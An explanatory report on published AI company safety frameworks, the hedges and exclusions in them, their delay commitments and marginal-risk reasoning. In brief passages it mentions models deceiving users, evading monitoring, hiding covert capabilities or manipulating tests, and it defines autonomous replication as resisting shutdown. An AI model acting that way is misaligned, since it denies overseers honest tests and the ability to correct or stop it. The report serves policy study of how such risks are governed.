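# What AI safety frameworks decline to promise, and what their exclusions leave uncovered

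## What is an AI safety framework, and what counts as declining to promise?

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

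A framework contains promises, such as to test a model before release, and hedges, which are statements that limit what the document promises or claims. For example, a company may exclude a kind of harm, keep the right to rewrite the policy, or warn that its tests can miss some of a model's abilities. A reader who skips the hedges will overestimate what the company has agreed to.

### From one company's policy to law

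METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI published a first version of its own in December. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

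The Seoul text, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), asks each signatory to assess its models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training." The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, and describes what it will do when a model reaches them. It agrees "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The company decides how much this seemingly strong promise covers, because it sets the threshold itself.

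The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and that more than half of these frameworks were announced that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

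METR compared the twelve policies and found nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds and model weight security. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls.

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
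|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All twelve companies planned for changes to their own policies, while eight set conditions for halting development. A company counts if its policy includes the element at all, which is a low bar. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria and gave low scores. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had met them.

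The texts also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. METR's comparison used *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic described as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks," and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

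Lawmakers have built on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' frameworks.

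Approaching legal deadlines had a visible effect. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks, either new or updated. It found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

As a result, a company may now have two frameworks. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework and also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Anyone who cites "the company's framework" should check which one is meant.

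### The documents around a framework

A framework describes how a company intends to act. Other documents report on what it did, or set rules for it from outside.

Legislatures write laws that apply to certain developers, and regulators enforce them. Standards bodies write management standards for organizations of all kinds. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work, and an auditor can certify a company against it. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary guidance.

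A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards to customers, researchers and the press. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among other topics, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), false statements, deception of users, and attempts by the model to evade monitoring. It includes test results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from the evaluation group Apollo Research.

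Anthropic also publishes risk reports that are not tied to particular releases. Its current policy requires one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company must give its overall assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The limitations section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

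In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met its threshold for automated AI research, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because, to count the threshold as met, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains.

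Outside evaluators write for the public and for policymakers, but they depend on the companies for access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Other reports cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part in the pilot behind it.

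### How a threshold works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. In a typical case from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes two tests in this structure. The company first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. If it does, the company then asks whether the safeguards it has added make the model acceptable to deploy or train further. A company can therefore release a model with a dangerous ability if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

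OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the sequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model is Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards starting during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

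On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened security, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls. By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the stronger safeguards this required. OpenAI released Astra within days. It limited the public version to defensive uses and opened the more advanced functions in stages through a program for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

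OpenAI's own staff make the decisions at each step. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no number for "sufficiently." The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

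### Four kinds of hedge

An *exclusion* is a statement or definition that puts a harm, a stage of development, a person or a model outside a document's scope. For example, OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." Under these criteria, OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new (in the sense that nobody could cause the same outcome without advanced AI), and either immediate or beyond remedy. A harm that builds slowly and that society could repair fails the last criterion, however many people it affects. The Frontier Model Forum defends this kind of narrow scope by arguing that extreme risks leave little time to react and so warrant unusual measures in advance.

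A *condition* makes a promise hold only if something else is true, such as rivals doing the same. For example, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

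The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do. A company that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful rivals. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the marginal approach can also cause a problem it calls "risk creep," in which many models each add a little risk and the small additions compound into a large one.

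With a *reservation*, the author keeps the right to judge, change or depart from the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, "will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. (The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role.) Less obviously, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations," so it can drop a safeguard and still comply if it reports the change. The policy adds only that Anthropic should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

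A *limit of evidence* is a statement of what a test, report or certificate cannot show. OpenAI regards any one-time test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling." People keep finding better ways to prompt a model and connect it to tools, so a model that fails a dangerous task in testing may manage it a few months after release. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may become able to "detect and manipulate testing."

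### Exclusion, silence and "handled elsewhere"

A company can also leave a risk out of its framework without mentioning it. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons and gives no reason for their absence, although METR had listed both under the earlier version 2.2. Anthropic does state that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive," but a reader cannot tell from that sentence whether the company studied a particular risk and dismissed it, or manages it in some other way.

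OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is easier to assess because the company gives reasons that critics can dispute. It has no capability threshold for these weapons either, but it says that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, fissile material is hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It lists nuclear weapons as an area for further research.

An exclusion may also point to another document. OpenAI assigns persuasion to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and to its bans on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, but saying so does not handle them. A reader can check whether the other documents contain a threshold or only a rule of conduct. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, lists harmful manipulation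 among its risk tiers.

A company may openly decline to guard against a risk at a given level, as Anthropic did with insider threats. In May 2025 it widened an exclusion in its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it then required for models above certain thresholds, to include all sophisticated insiders and all insiders controlled by a state. In the changelog of its current policy, Anthropic reasoned that the weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model would not change the risk much. The changelog names no other document that covers the threat. Under the current policy, Anthropic does plan to monitor insiders, but at the higher threshold for automated research.

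## Do companies promise to stop if a model is too dangerous?

Some do, but only under conditions, and they judge for themselves whether the conditions hold. Anthropic came closest to an unconditional promise in 2023, when it publicly committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Its current policy requires a delay in only two situations, and both depend on what other companies are doing.

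### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the safeguards for a model's level were not ready, the company had to wait until they were. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it had agreed to wait for safeguards that it had not yet described. When it announced version 3.0, the company explained that it had hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more about models that capable (Anthropic, 2026).

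The revisions of 2024 and 2025 kept the promise but loosened some of the rules around it. Version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that it had finished one round of tests three days late and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. In version 2.1, the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

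By early 2026, models were approaching the undefined levels. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its safety framework and gave three reasons for the new version.

One problem was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but evidence like this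 persuaded few people.

Anthropic also argued that governments had moved slowly and had come to favor competitiveness over safety. Its last reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher requirements. The research organization RAND has a five-level security scale for model weights, and it describes the top level, which should stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the higher ASLs to make compliance easy, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

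Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Four smaller revisions followed, most recently version 3.4 in July. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it called a clarification. In the current version, it goes slightly further, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies, but neither statement requires it to pause.

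### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a table that has two columns of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first column lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second lists what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the recommendations in the second column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

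| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, such as filters on requests and rewards for finding jailbreaks | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
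| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth level | It does not say |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on models' abilities and behavior, on monitoring and on overall risk | Argue strongly that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
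| Automated research | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, audit models' alignment and improve its search for jailbreaks | Argue strongly that no user, insider or AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a powerful state | It expects only to lead the industry |

The recommendations describe an outcome, a strong argument that a catastrophe is unlikely, while the plans mostly describe work to be done. Anthropic could finish every project on its list for automated research and still be unable to make the recommended argument. The recommended standard for that threshold is very demanding and would, for instance, require controls that stop even the company's chief executive from misusing its models.

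The company plans are also less binding than the word "plan" suggests. Many come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on and calls "not hard commitments." Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is falling short. In April 2026 it reported achieving two goals, including launching its security research projects, and then set more detailed goals for those projects.

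Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to discuss whether the company has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. Readers can therefore learn of a shortfall, but the policy does not require Anthropic to stop because of one.

### When Anthropic must delay

Anthropic made narrower promises in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three scenarios involving competitors. Two of the scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

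The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies if the company has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then produce a strong argument, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

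The "Competitors have strong safety measures" scenario applies when the race is closer. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then reduce risk overall at least as much as those competitors do, and must delay until it does.

The remaining scenario, "General upleveling," applies when a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, even if no highly capable models are involved. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but will "not necessarily delay."

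Anthropic decides whether any of these scenarios has arisen, and the appendix provides for no outside arbiter. The company warns that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgment. This difficulty is real, because rivals keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. But it also means Anthropic must delay only when it has strong evidence about what other companies keep private.

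The scenarios also leave out the case that worries people most. Suppose four rivals are about to build highly capable models, and three are careful but one is reckless. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The commitment that requires all competitors to have strong safety measures does not apply either, because the reckless company lacks them. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model was. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, since it promises to wait only when waiting would not give the lead to a less careful company.

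These definitions began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold. "Anthropic in the lead" would apply only if a highly capable model were imminent and no competitor were close behind. The second condition looks doubtful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November 30 essay that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

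Outsiders have little means of checking whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. It requires roughly a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models, and the November decision depends on such forecasts.

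Anthropic can also change the definition. In version 3.4, it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define. Any change to the definition also changes when Appendix A can require a delay.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

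OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account, but starts from the opposite default. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the rival has done so and stays more protective than the rival.

When rivals' actions cannot be confirmed, OpenAI's stricter requirements remain in force, while Anthropic's duty to delay does not begin. OpenAI's clause is therefore more cautious on paper. But OpenAI can easily stay more protective than a very careless rival, and it decides for itself whether the overall risk has risen.

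Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. For example, if two companies have equally dangerous models and only one secures its model weights well, a thief can steal the other company's model, so the first company's security does little to protect the public. This is a claim about how well safeguards work and does not release Google DeepMind from any duty, but it gives the company a reason not to adopt such safeguards alone.

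### The arithmetic of marginal risk

These clauses all rely to some extent on the idea of marginal risk. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the reasoning works.

If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. The table shows how this risk changes if one developer stops, or if all of them become less careful.

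| What happens | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten continue at 1% each | 9.6% |
| One stops and the other nine stay at 1% | 8.6% |
| One stops and one of the others rises to 3% | 10.5% |
| One stops and the other nine fall to 0.8% each | 7.0% |
| All ten continue but become less careful, at 2% each | 18.3% |

A developer that wants to continue can point out that stopping removes only about one percentage point of risk. Stopping may even do harm if a less careful rival takes over the developer's customers and staff. An increase in the rival's own risk to 2% would cancel the benefit, and an increase to 3% would leave the world worse off.

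Someone who wants the developer to stop can use the same figures. Each of the ten companies can say that it adds only about one percentage point of risk, but if all ten continue for that reason, the total risk is nearly one in ten. If each also relaxes its safeguards because the others have, the total almost doubles. A company that stops might also reduce the pressure on the rest or persuade a government to act, which would lower the risk by more than the company's own share.

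So the dispute is mainly about how rivals would respond, which the arithmetic cannot settle. It does show that a company can't justify continuing just because it adds little risk. If the other nine would behave the same either way, stopping still makes the world safer by about one point. The company has to argue that its departure would make the others more dangerous, or that the benefits of its work outweigh the risk it adds.

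Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. It defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems," which takes the conduct of rivals as given. But if Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and uses this argument to proceed, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, an account of the benefits of continuing, and a description of what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small.

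RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), offered another version of the calculation. In it, AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does, so stopping alone is a bad bet. These figures are also only illustrative, and they leave out the possibility that Anthropic's stopping would cause others to slow down. If a general slowdown would give AI a 95% chance of turning out well, stopping would be the better bet as long as it had more than about a 57% chance of causing one. Few people on either side would put the odds that high today, but they would be higher if rivals had already agreed to slow down together.

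### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

Anthropic's main defense is that it faces a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but a developer that is careful alone loses out. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

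Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments, and he expected some to be upset.

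If Karnofsky is right, the old promise was weaker than it looked, so Anthropic gave up less in 2026 than the headlines suggested. But that doesn't help people who had relied on the stronger reading. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He gives no examples of these practices, but a promise to pause could be one. Anyone who joined for that reason before 2026 had already made their decision when Anthropic revised the promise.

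GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it will not follow. It also values the new roadmaps and risk reports, but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. Its main worry is that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

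GovAI's argument depends on whether Anthropic would have broken the old promise. Nobody can now find out, because the company rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep. Some evidence suggests the promise was working at lower levels. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests, which it needed to comply with ASL-3. Critics can reasonably ask why, if the rule had worked, Anthropic dropped it just before its hardest test. Anthropic answers that the ASL-3 safeguards were achievable at reasonable cost and the later ones might not be. If nobody could meet the rule, the company would have to either halt indefinitely or rewrite it.

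Some critics reject the strategy as a whole. Amodei believes in a "race to the top," in which Anthropic adopts good practices and market pressure leads others to copy them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate," so he does not think the trade is worth it. In terms of the invented numbers, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's participation adds its own risk and also raises the risk from its rivals.

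The Future of Life Institute also published a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" toward AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, made the same criticism. The old promise would have interrupted such a race only if a model had reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready.

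### The delay of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause that its policy had not promised. Amodei wrote in a November 30 essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz adds that the company would postpone the training further if needed.

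Anthropic had given little sign that it would do this alone. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for the whole industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic unconditionally to only one step, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. The rest of his plan needed coordination among companies or governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). But public agreement does not trigger Appendix A, which requires strong evidence about rivals' actual safety measures. After reading Anthropic's investor prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would not slow down by itself.

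A six-week delay can take away a good part of Anthropic's lead but give the world very little extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, asked instead how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, put the median at two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

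Another measure in the essay has a larger effect in the same model. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop.

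Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower. Readers can't tell from the announcement alone, but embedded evaluators could at least confirm that no pretraining took place. They would find it harder to judge whether Anthropic was right to resume, because Amodei's announcement refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" without giving a measure of either.

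The delay is evidence about Anthropic's intentions. The company gave up some time in a close race when its policy did not clearly require it to, and a company that cared only about winning probably would not have done that. The delay also shows that a short pause by one company is commercially possible. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a long halt would cost.

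The delay is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure. The company chose when the delay would start and how long it would last, and can end it without giving anyone a reason. A promise matters most when the company would rather not keep it, for example because a rival has just released a better model. The events of November did not test that situation, and Appendix A requires a delay in it only if rivals are also careful.

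Amodei wrote one sentence that sounds like a promise to stop. He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He does not say what evidence would change the company's view, and the sentence appears in a personal essay rather than in the policy. Under the policy, Amodei is one of the two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

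## Which kinds of harm do the company frameworks leave out?

The frameworks focus on catastrophes and leave most smaller harms to other policies. They also differ in which catastrophic risks they cover. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI's has none for persuasion, while Google DeepMind's has thresholds for both. A promise to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards usually applies only to the risks the company lists, so an unlisted risk can grow very large without triggering the promise.

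### How a definition excludes

A company decides what to test for partly by defining how severe a harm must be to count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives two examples, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems." Anthropic sets no number of deaths and deliberately avoids legal definitions. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

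Suppose someone used a model to make a chemical weapon and killed 400 people. The attack would fall outside OpenAI's definition, because 400 deaths is short of thousands. It would probably fall outside Anthropic's too, since 400 deaths would not destabilize the world, though that is arguable. The attack would count under OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which includes the legal test of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

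Safeguards may still cover the smaller attack. A company uses its definition to choose which capabilities to watch, and a model that could help someone kill thousands with a chemical weapon could also help someone kill hundreds. Safeguards against the larger attack would hinder the smaller one too. The definition matters more for harms that rarely reach a catastrophic scale, such as harassment or bad medical advice, because it then gives the company no reason to track the capability. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many harms below the severe level, and Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

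An outsider can check a scenario against OpenAI's numbers, but the framework excludes any harm just below them. Anthropic's wording lets the company include a harm that nobody foresaw, but also lets it exclude one without contradicting itself. The wording doesn't mention speed, so a slow breakdown of political institutions around the world could count as "fundamental destabilization," but none of the policy's thresholds addresses such a breakdown.

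Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on the term "severe harm" but gives no figure for it. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of thresholds for models that could cause "significant but not severe harm." So far these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and models that might undermine human control. The attack that killed 400 people might fall in this lower band, but without figures only Google DeepMind can say where the boundary between significant and severe harm lies.

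### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks only risks that meet five criteria, which it based partly on an earlier framework from Meta. For each criterion, the last column of the table gives invented examples of risks that could fail it.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from an AI capability to severe harm | A danger that nobody has yet worked out in detail |
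| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | An ability that nobody knows how to test |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches OpenAI's definition of severe harm | A crime wave that costs $20 billion |
| Net new | An outcome that the same attacker could not achieve at that scale or cost without advanced AI, using tools from about 2021 | Help that a search engine already gave |
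| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | A gradual decline that society can reverse |

The last criterion uses "or," so a harm fails it only if it is both gradual and repairable. A cyberattack that disabled a country's banks for a week would meet it even if the banks later recovered, because people would feel the harm at once. A slow harm can also meet it if nobody could repair it.

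If AI-assisted fraud cost the world $50 billion a year, the losses would reach $300 billion after six years, as much as an enormous cyberattack might cost in a day. The cyberattack would meet the criterion, but the fraud probably wouldn't, because its losses build up gradually and banks and police can act against them.

The best argument for this rule is that people have time to notice a slow harm and respond. A company that releases a model capable of designing a new virus may have no chance to correct its mistake, so it makes sense to prepare for that case first. But extra time only helps if people act. OpenAI asks whether feasible remedies exist, but a remedy can be feasible even if nobody agrees to pay for it. Some slow harms also make people less able to respond. If AI gradually made people worse at telling true reports from false ones, they would find it harder to agree that anything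 needed fixing.

A harm may also look repairable in its early years and become permanent later. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and could add such a risk, but it would have to recognize the change in time.

Requiring that a risk be measurable can exclude a danger simply because the science is young. In April 2025 OpenAI split up its single category for model autonomy. It kept tracking self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of "Research Categories" because their threat models were not mature enough. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over a long series of steps without human direction. Autonomous replication is the ability to survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources without human help.

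The move changes what OpenAI promises to do. OpenAI tests for tracked risks before each release that its framework covers, and a model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. For research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve its tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists possible responses, such as requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is capable of long-range autonomy and has reached a threshold in a tracked category.

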